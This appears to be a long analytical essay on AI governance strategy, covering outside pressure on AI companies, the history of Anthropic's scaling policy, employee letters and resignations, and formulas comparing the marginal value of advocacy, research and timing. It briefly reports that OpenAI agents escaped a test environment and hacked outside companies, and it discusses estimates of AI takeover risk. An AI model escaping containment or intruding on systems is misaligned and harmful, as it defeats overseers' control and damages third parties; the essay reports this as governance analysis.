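| Published safety ratings | Its reputation compared with rivals' | Few buyers choose a model by its safety grade |
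| Customers | Sales | Some large customers want fewer restrictions |
| Investors | Money for chips and staff | Other investors will take their place |
| Litigation | Damages, and disclosure of internal documents | Cases are slow and often fail |
| Press exposure | Recruits, customers and officials' goodwill | Attention moves on |

The cost of meeting a request matters as much as the strength of the pressure behind it. If a boycott cut Anthropic's roughly $65 billion in annual revenue by 1%, the company would lose $650 million over a year. It would lose about the same amount from a one-month delay to a product that brings in an eighth of its revenue. A delay also lets rivals catch up, so executives might well prefer the boycott.

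Companies are more likely to agree to requests that are easy to meet. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June after researchers objected that it had obscured when its Fable 5 model was applying safeguards. Telling users about a safeguard takes little effort, and the researchers were potential customers and recruits.

Customers can also push a company towards taking more risk. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limits military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon still signed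 deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions.

Employees have more power when they are ready to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. But employees' power helps safety only if they want the company to be safer, and here they used it to overrule a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

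Investors can ask for influence in return for money, but they may also see caution as a cost. In a filing before it sold shares to the public in November, Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). One small shareholder can hardly threaten a company of that size, but a listed company can be sued for misleading investors about its risks, so Anthropic's critics now have official statements to check.

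Litigation can be useful even when it fails. Elon Musk lost a lawsuit against OpenAI in May, but the case made internal emails public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Newer lawsuits against AI companies concern losses of control (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). If courts make companies pay for harm their agents cause, precautions will save them money.

Safety ratings need backing from someone with money or authority. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and the best overall grade in summer 2025 was a C+. Companies would have a much stronger reason to improve if an insurer used such grades to set premiums, or a government department used them to decide what to buy.

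### From an evaluator's idea to a legal duty

The best-documented case of outsiders changing company practice is the written safety policy. Under such a policy, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 and discussed it with companies. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

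The if-then form made the policy easy to accept. People who disagreed about when AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did, and the expensive precautions lay in the future. Anthropic defined the nearer levels of safeguards in detail, including ASL-3, which covered models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

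Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had hoped the policy would work. Requiring safeguards before a model could launch was meant to make staff across the company treat them as urgent. The policy was also meant to encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, which governments might then turn into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

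Some of this happened. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic's example probably helped, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments also got 16 companies to promise to publish such policies. Some of the later policies may owe more to that promise than to Anthropic.

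California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act now all require companies to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. An evaluator proposed such frameworks, and they became a legal requirement in California within about two years. It probably helped that the largest companies were already writing them.

### When the promise became expensive

Anthropic first had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It built classifiers, separate models that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable. In the same month it narrowed the security part of the standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and Anthropic changed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse at this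 level would come from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the timing is awkward because the company relaxed a requirement just as it had to start meeting it.

The next levels looked much harder. RAND, a research organisation, had said that meeting a security standard meant to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

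On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Its reason was that if one developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay only in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
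| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation that most worries people who fear a race. Anthropic gave up the promise before this situation had arisen, as the company acknowledged, so nobody could see whether it would keep it.

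Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Outside review was required only in narrow circumstances, but in April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request a review (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that, from 2024, a little-noticed footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They think it is better to be honest about these constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

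They also make a good point against the change. If a company stopped work, everyone would notice, and governments might act. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies continuing would have much less effect. If the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give companies' safety promises no weight. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized the policy on different grounds, calling it a "veneer of safety" that had always neglected the harm chatbots do now.

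Such promises deserve some weight, because this one did lead to the classifiers. Anthropic kept it while compliance was reasonably easy, but not once compliance threatened its position against rivals. Its board could also change the policy at any time. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented that, since it lets a company revise its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anyone negotiating a promise like this should therefore ask who can change it and what the company would lose by doing so.

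The highest threshold in the new policy is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is close to the threshold, though METR used a later baseline. Crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of internal work and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but it doesn't require a pause unless one of the first two situations in the table applies.

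### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, a smaller request than slowing down now. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The total passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

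The letter had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)), and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the effort in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The companies risked little by supporting it, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would leave none of them behind. Such a slowdown would also address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

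Six weeks later, on 9 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. The post went viral. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, within days, heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Meanwhile the companies kept competing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic went public in November.

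The executives' statements came after the letter and the resignation, but that order is weak evidence that either one caused them. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. That incident and the growing share of AI research done by AI could explain both the letter and what executives said later.

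The letter may still have made it easier for executives to agree in public, by showing them that many staff at their own and rival companies would support it. The resignation more likely explains the timing of the calls, since they followed so soon after it. Saying more would require an account from an executive who changed position and could explain why.

### The statement against Anthropic

Two months after Coxon resigned, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public attack on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, and declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some have commercial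 interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge describes the company's strategy accurately, though people disagree about whether that strategy is defensible. The second is also true, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. The third is more debatable. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some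 ways and weaker in others, but might be no better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company at the front can lead the others to be more careful. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it wants "a race to the top on safety", and that it has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This answers the general complaint but not the specific ones. After Coxon resigned, the company had also told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which could be true even if those safeguards are not enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

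The statement didn't stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Large investors usually place their orders before trading starts, so the statement probably came too late to affect many of them. The company's value later fell to around $1 trillion, but there is no evidence that the statement was the reason.

A bigger weakness is that the statement doesn't ask Anthropic to do anything specific. Its signatories would have struggled to agree on a request, since some want AI to slow down and others want it to speed up. If Anthropic restored its pause commitment, it would be unclear whether the coalition was satisfied. Singling out the company that promised most may also lead its rivals to conclude that promising nothing is safer. But critics have good reason to penalize a company for withdrawing a promise, because a promise it can withdraw without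 penalty isn't worth much.

### Working inside a company

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan for developing the most advanced models safely, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Both thought the danger was real, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, so they probably disagreed about whether someone can reduce it from inside an AI company.

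The main argument for joining an AI company is access. Policy staff, lawyers and security managers can affect a decision while it is still a draft, and they learn things that outsiders don't. Under Anthropic's policy, employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, while METR had to leave most of its strongest evidence out of its published assessment. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Outside pressure also makes insiders more useful, because an employee arguing for delay can point to what regulators and reporters will ask.

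However, employees gradually become less independent. Someone paid partly in shares loses money if the company slows down, and may come to find the arguments for continuing more convincing. Anyone who is good at a non-research job also helps the company raise money, win customers and pass regulatory checks, all of which help it race, though the company might have hired someone just as good. Influence is also harder to gain than it used to be. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew.

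This autumn, an Anthropic policy employee who saw the draft bill early might have narrowed the clause that overrode state laws, which the public learned about only through a leak. But the employee might also have spent the following week defending that clause to congressional staff.

Employees can also influence a company by leaving. Coxon's signature was one of more than a thousand on the July letter, but Coxon's resignation made news around the world because it came from an insider. A person can do this only once, and reporters will probably care less about the tenth resignation than the first. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 keeps a written list of lines the company must not cross, and has said that crossing any of them would be a reason to quit. Writing such a list before joining is sensible, since it is harder to be honest about where the lines are after a few years of salary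 and shares.

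## Comparing the value of extra effort on each route

Someone who could take a policy job at an AI company could often also brief legislators, draft laws or train others to do so. To choose well, they need to know what one more worker would add to each route. A route's past achievements are a poor guide, because a newcomer gets the work that earlier people left undone.

### A comparison in five steps

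The method is to choose one outcome, estimate how much each route could change it, count the people already working on each route, allow for diminishing returns, and then check which assumptions, if changed, would reverse the answer.

Suppose a funder can pay for one more person for a year and wants to compare the routes by their effect on a single outcome. The outcome is a US law, in force by the end of 2028, that lets a federal body stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Without a fixed outcome, people tend to judge each route by a different measure, such as papers published or meetings held.

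To estimate how much a route could change the outcome, it helps to ask what would happen if the number of people on it doubled. The funder guesses that doubling the number of people who brief congressional offices would raise the chance of the law by 3 percentage points, and that doubling the number who draft legal text would raise it by 2. The funder then counts 50 people briefing and 15 drafting. On the usual assumption about diminishing returns, one more person adds about:

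gain = 1.44 × d / x

Here d is the gain from doubling the effort on a route, and x is the number of people already on it. One more briefer adds 0.09 points and one more drafter adds 0.19, so an extra drafter is worth about twice as much, even though drafting as a whole looked less promising.

These figures are invented, and a real funder's would be mostly guesses, so the last step matters. The answer reverses if there are more than 33 drafters, and the funder may well have missed some because Congress employs its own lawyers to write bills. It also reverses if doubling the briefers would add 7 points instead of 3, or if a drafter costs more than about twice as much as a briefer. The funder could find out the number of drafters and the salaries with a few phone calls, but would still have to judge how many points doubling the briefers would add.

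### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually describe this calculation with three terms. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more person represents. Multiplying them gives the good done by one more person:

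(good / share solved) × (share solved / % more effort) × (% more effort / extra person)

The last factor is proportional to 1/x. Adding one person to a group of 10 increases effort by 10%, but adding one to a group of 200 increases it by only 0.5%.

If tractability stays the same however many people are working, the total value of a route is V = k ln x, where k combines importance and tractability. The marginal value is the slope of that curve, k/x. Each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69k, whether the route grows from 10 people to 20 or from 200 to 400. (The 1.44 in the funder's formula is 1/0.69.)

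Returns of this kind are plausible when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If it is equally likely to need 10 to 20 years of work, 20 to 40, or 40 to 80, then each doubling of effort has the same chance of solving it. Such returns are also plausible because people tend to do the most promising work first.

The formula fails when very few people work on a route, because it gives the first person infinite value. ControlAI's one employee in Canada had plenty of work that nobody else was doing, but the Canadian Parliament can do only so much about American AI companies. The formula also fails where success needs a minimum amount of effort. Ending debate on most US Senate bills takes 60 votes, so advocates may get no law until they win over the 60th senator. Returns to extra effort can therefore rise before they fall.

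A small number of people working on a route can also be a warning. Although some routes have been overlooked, others have few people because everyone who tried them failed.

### Three and a half researchers for every advocate

The best-known use of this reasoning in AI governance is a head count from spring 2025. The director of CAIP, an advocacy group that closed later that year, used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title. There were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The director thought the ratio was backwards and wanted as many researchers as possible to move into advocacy.

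*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the 2026 essay on what policymakers believe, repeats the 3.6 figure and concludes that extra effort does more good through advocacy. It suggests one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three. Both writers ran groups that do advocacy, and CAIP was running out of money when its director made the count, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety groups as a donor in 2025, also found advocacy much more neglected than research.

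A simple model shows what the count implies. Let R be the number of researchers and A the number of advocates, and suppose both have logarithmic returns:

V = a ln R + b ln A

The constants a and b measure how much good a given percentage increase in research or advocacy would do. One more researcher adds a/R and one more advocate adds b/A. Dividing the second by the first gives the value of an advocate, measured in researchers:

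(b/A) / (a/R) = (R/A) × (b/a) = 3.6 × (b/a)

If 1% more research does as much good as 1% more advocacy, then b/a is 1 and an extra advocate is worth 3.6 extra researchers. An extra researcher is worth more than an extra advocate only if b/a is below about 0.28, which means that 1% more research does more good than 3.6% more advocacy.

The model can also be used to estimate the gain from redistributing people between the two sides. If b/a is 1, the best split of the same 258 people is 129 on each side. Reaching that split with no losses from switching would do as much good as enlarging the whole field by 22% in its present proportions, which would take about 56 new people. That gain is worthwhile but not transformative, and people who change jobs need time to learn the new one.

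### Which people to count

Several of the director's choices were debatable, and different ones change the ratio:

| Counting rule | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio | Research wins if b/a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Add CAIP's own ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it | 182 | 66 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
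| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Add those 64 and Epoch AI's 22 staff | 288.5 | 55.75 | 5.2 | 0.19 |

Advocates are scarcer whichever of these rules is used. But the director made quick judgements from public biographies and kept the list private, partly because some groups prefer a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check it. The count also left out government employees and most professors. It is now about 18 months old, and AI has since become an election issue.

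A more serious problem is that "research" covers very different kinds of work. The director ranked activities by their distance from AI companies' incentives. Passing or enforcing a law changes those incentives directly. Lobbying for the law is one step away, and drafting it or polling on it is two. Commentary on someone else's proposal is three steps away, and general theory is four. The director thought most governance research was theory or commentary, and perhaps 10% or 20% of the field should be drafting laws.

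The formula can be applied to drafters too. If only 20 of the 202 researchers were drafting legal text, and drafting and advocacy were equally important, one more drafter would be worth 2.8 more advocates. So the head count is a reason to move people out of general theory, but not necessarily into advocacy.

### Skill, missing proposals and opponents

The formula compares an average advocate with an average researcher, but people are seldom equally good at both jobs. Suppose someone is three times as productive as the average researcher but would be half as effective as the average advocate. With b/a at 1, moving to advocacy would multiply their value by 0.5 × 3.6 / 3, or 0.6, so they would do more good by staying in research. An average researcher who would also be half as effective as the average advocate would do more good by moving, because their value would be multiplied by 0.5 × 3.6,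 or 1.8.

The director admitted that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy dealing with strangers, which isn't what leads most people into research. A part-time advocate who pitches a bill twice a year never learns which version works, and can't justify paying for the contact databases and political news services that full-time lobbyists use. A bad advocate can also do harm, which the formula doesn't account for.

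Another objection is that advocacy needs research, because a lobbyist with no proposal has nothing to ask for. The director replied that a support worker's value depends on how many people they support. One surveyor makes a great difference to a building site with 1,000 workers, but if two friends are building a house, it would be absurd for one of them to survey full time.

This dependence doesn't by itself change the exchange rate, but the rate does change when one activity can't make up for a shortage of the other. If the value of the two activities is a product, R^a × A^b, instead of a sum, an extra advocate is still worth 3.6 × (b/a) researchers. But if each of 56 advocates needed two finished proposals a year and researchers wrote only 80, another advocate would add nothing.

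The director believed that the shortage was in advocacy, because many published ideas had waited years for someone to take them to Congress. There do seem to have been enough ideas. But after a paper explains why monitoring computing power would be useful, someone still has to write the legislative text, and the director also complained that researchers weren't doing this. Lobbyists and drafters may both have been in short supply.

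Opponents cause a different problem. In 2025 technology companies and their allies had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on EU digital policy, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament. If success depends on the advocates' share of all lobbying, A/(A + O), where O is the number of opponents, then the value of one more advocate is:

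O / (A + O)²

With 56 advocates against 900 opponents, doubling the number of advocates lowers the value of the next one by only about 11%. Under logarithmic returns, it would fall by half. A movement much smaller than its opponent can therefore grow a great deal before the value of another advocate falls much. But in the same model, each advocate adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the movement's share of the total. A low head count is therefore much weaker evidence of high marginal value when the other side has 16 times as many people.

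### How much advocacy and research each achieve

This arithmetic doesn't determine b/a, and there is little direct evidence. In late 2024 the director met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025 one congressional district office asked for material explaining what a data centre was. People can correct such ignorance in conversation, without new research, which suggests that advocacy is highly valuable. But CAIP's 406 meetings produced three identifiable accepted edits, and few offices can still be unaware of data centres after this year's elections.

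The value of research is just as hard to isolate. *AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Defenders of research point out that most of the work behind it was research, and that this made it credible. The CAIP director called the main document advocacy because it contrasts a disastrous race with a better ending in which the White House brings in outside oversight. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a problem for any formula that puts each person's work into one category.

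A third participant in that exchange argued that Vance was still far from changing policy because he had read the scenario. Now that the research was finished, its authors could probably achieve more by meeting the hundred to a thousand most important people than by doing further research. Those meetings would still depend on the earlier research, because congressional staff ask why developers can't just program in the right goals, or why existing laws aren't enough, and a general lobbyist often has no good answer.

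Recruiting famous supporters also has diminishing returns. The CAIP director thought that the first famous computer scientist to back a policy could transform its prospects, but that the tenth mostly added to a survey count. Research meant to win over such people is worth much less once the first few have backed the policy, unless policymakers stop listening to those few.

### What political will might buy

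So far the outcome has been a law, but many people in this field care about the chance that AI systems escape human control and take over. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has estimated that chance for different levels of political will. In the weak case, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In the strong case, countries agree to slow AI development and enforce the agreement.

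Greenblatt first put the risk at about 45% in the weak case and 7% in the strong one. The later figure for the strong case is about 19%, using definitions that match *AI 2040*. In that work, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend such an agreement between the US and China. Greenblatt added that the benefit depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan and how firm their commitment is.

If advocacy raises the chance of the strong case by Δp, the fall in risk is:

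Δp × (risk in the weak case − risk in the strong case)

The gap is now 45 − 19 = 26 percentage points. Raising the chance of the strong case by 0.1 points would reduce the risk by 0.001 × 26 = 0.026 points, or about 1 in 3,800. With the earlier gap of 38 points, the reduction would have been 0.038 points. For a risk that could kill billions of people, even the smaller reduction would justify a large budget.

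Δp, the change in the chance of success from extra effort, is hard to estimate. Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* team puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. By the time of a podcast interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed an estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. These are estimates of the overall chance, but a funder needs to know how much one more advocate would change it. Whether or not governments reach such an agreement, nobody can repeat the same conditions with fewer advocates to see if the outcome would differ.

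One person might think that doubling the number of American advocates would raise the chance of the strong case by 0.1 points, and another might think 5. Neither estimate is obviously unreasonable. Under the funder's formula, an extra advocate would then reduce takeover risk by between 0.0007 and 0.034 points, a 50-fold range. Greenblatt's revision changed the answer by a factor of only about 1.5. Someone with an hour for the calculation would do better to use it estimating Δp, including whether clumsy advocacy could make it negative.

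The gap might not measure the effect of political will either. Governments might reach an agreement because AI had already done something alarming, and the systems they had to control would then be unusually dangerous. Or the countries that agreed might be unusually competent in other ways. Estimating what advocacy adds requires comparing worlds that differ only in political will. A modest law that moves the world part of the way from the weak case to the strong one could also reduce risk, even without a treaty.

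A funder can more easily judge whether three more people could affect a nearer outcome, such as a Senate committee approving an enforceable testing law. The funder then has to estimate how much the law would reduce the risk, which is also uncertain, but people can argue about the two estimates separately.

### What AI safety leaders would fund

In February 2026, 58 of the 59 leaders whose forecasts appeared earlier also chose up to three areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. About 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked 10th of 14.

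The question was about extra resources, so a leader who considered technical research the most valuable area could still leave it out because it was less neglected, already having more money and people than the others. The result also isn't evidence for favouring advocates over governance researchers, since "policy and governance" can include both.

The leaders also rated whether each area of risk should get more or less effort, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The use of AI by a person or group to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, scored −0.14. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later towards less.

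As with the forecasts, the sample limits what anyone can conclude from the poll. The critic who objected to the guest list also complained that the organisers had recommended memos by prominent members of the favoured cluster, polled the guests, and then presented the results as what leaders think. Those memos argued for more attention to human power grabs. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

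The same critic thought the wording was confusing. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, with more for one area meaning less for another, while others may have voted to expand everything. Another critic objected that the survey averaged a few real leaders with many people who had much less influence, and asked whether the organisers had invited the strongest dissenters. The results are a fair guide to what this group would welcome in a grant application, but weak evidence of b/a, because the respondents relied on much the same uncertain judgements as everyone else.

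Memos written for the meeting broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people, not money. If so, the best route for a skilled person's time can differ from the best route for a donation. An excellent organiser might do the most good by starting an advocacy group, while a donor with no such person to support might do better to pay for training. Asya Bergal of the funder Coefficient Giving has argued that many people about to join research organisations would have more impact by starting or joining groups that recruit and train others. One respondent thought that existing fellowships mostly served as internships for AI companies, and wanted programmes for experienced people who could lead new organisations.

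### The case for technical research

The CAIP director's complaint was about governance research. When a reader defended technical safety work, the director had no objection to it and agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invented them. So someone who accepts everything above about the shortage of advocates could still choose technical research.

Greenblatt's figures lend some support to technical work. Suppose the strong case has a 10% chance, which is within the *AI 2040* team's range. A technical advance that cut the takeover risk in the weak case from 45% to 44% would then reduce the overall risk by 0.9 percentage points, because the weak case has a 90% chance. Advocates would have to raise the chance of the strong case by about 3.5 points to achieve the same reduction. Technical work also helps without anyone's permission, provided the companies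 use it.

A slowdown would still need technical research to make use of the extra time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even under the *AI 2040* plan there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Engineers can also make an agreement easier to reach, because the plan relies on devices that verify what a data centre is doing, and these need more development. *AI 2040* estimates that the devices would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

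The best argument against this is that companies don't use the safety measures that already exist. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, and calculated that a company adopting every good practice in the industry would get 59%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but that companies have less time for them and are less willing to adopt them than Shlegeris once expected. It is unclear how well such measures would work on far more capable systems. If adoption is the obstacle, inventing more measures would achieve little.

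That argument is strongest for expensive measures. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt cheap ones, so research that lowers the cost of safety can substitute for political will. A shared library of tested safeguards would lower it, because each company now builds its own and the smaller ones have only a handful of safety staff. Research that demonstrates a danger can also help advocates directly. The essay on political will, which is not biased towards research, reports that its author uses one experiment on misbehaving AI agents in nearly all presentations to policymakers.

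### The case for more governance research

Governance research does most good if political will is going to rise anyway, perhaps after an accident, because what governments then do depends on the plans available. By one account of Greenblatt's view, a nearly ideal version of the strong case would have about half the risk of the expected version, or about 9.5% instead of 19%. If the strong case has a 10% chance, getting the plan right would reduce overall risk by 0.95 percentage points, even with no increase in political support. No research programme could be sure of achieving that whole reduction, and according to the essay, good implementation depends largely on how committed the politicians are. But research would only need to achieve a small part of it to compete with advocacy.

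Research can also show that advocates are asking for the wrong thing. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that acting early will lock in bad rules, partly out of distrust of the government that would apply them. The essay replies that this risk is small compared with a takeover risk of about one in two. That reply supports measures that reduce takeover risk, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular measure does so, or whether it would also give a president or a company too much power. The essay also calls for funders to pay for research that might prove it wrong.

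Some research makes each hour of advocacy more effective. A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying warned against seeing audience research as competing with advocacy, because companies use large amounts of such data and some messages put people off. In an experiment with about 3,500 people, Social Change Lab compared how willing each of 11 harms from AI made them to act. If a result like that made 56 advocates 5% more effective, it would be worth nearly three more advocates.

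The news and the strength of a coalition usually decide whether a bill passes, which is why the CAIP director doubted that better policy design was worth much. But a bill's wording still matters after it passes. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, for example, stays at $1 million until the legislature amends the law.

The director also said that commentary on other people's proposals becomes useful only once somebody has drafted a concrete policy, competent advocates are promoting it, and powerful politicians are listening. Few AI proposals met those conditions in spring 2025. The federal bills now before Congress come much closer, so a researcher who finds a loophole in an enforcement clause and gets a correction to the sponsor's office may add more than another advocate repeating that AI is dangerous.

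## Deciding when effort is worth most

Correcting an enforcement clause can be valuable while the sponsor is still redrafting the bill, but is nearly worthless after the final vote. Most timing decisions are harder because nobody knows the deadline. For example, a four-year training programme makes little sense for someone who expects AI to automate its own development next year, but a lot of sense for someone who expects that in 2045.

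### Five effects of timing

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects of timing. One favours late work and the other four favour early work.

Nearsightedness is a reason to work later, because people see distant problems less clearly and work done long in advance is more likely to address the wrong one. For example, Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice not to count later training towards compute thresholds soon looked wrong because developers changed how they train models. Someone drafting the same rule today would know about that change.

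Course setting means finding out whether a plan is wrong and changing it if it is. An early change improves more of the work that follows. The 2025 count of 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate was an attempt at course setting. If that balance is wrong, correcting it now would affect the work in every later year.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in skill, influence or efficiency. A forecaster who spends a year making and scoring practice forecasts will make better forecasts for the rest of their career. Ord also counted steps that make an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement, and such steps would have helped the Center for AI Policy.

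Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, whereas an hour's pay invested in the stock market might buy two hours of work after two or three decades. In governance, an example would be a fellowship whose graduates hire and train other congressional staff. Growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

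Serial depth matters when work has stages that must happen in order. Before inspectors can verify compliance with an agreement on AI, engineers have to design the verification devices, other engineers have to try to defeat them, and a factory has to make them. Ten times as many people couldn't do this in a tenth of the time. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early.

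He thought, as a rough judgement, that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He advised spending the next decade mainly on building resources that would be useful whatever happened, such as money and political influence, and leaving most direct work until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or that attracted recruits.

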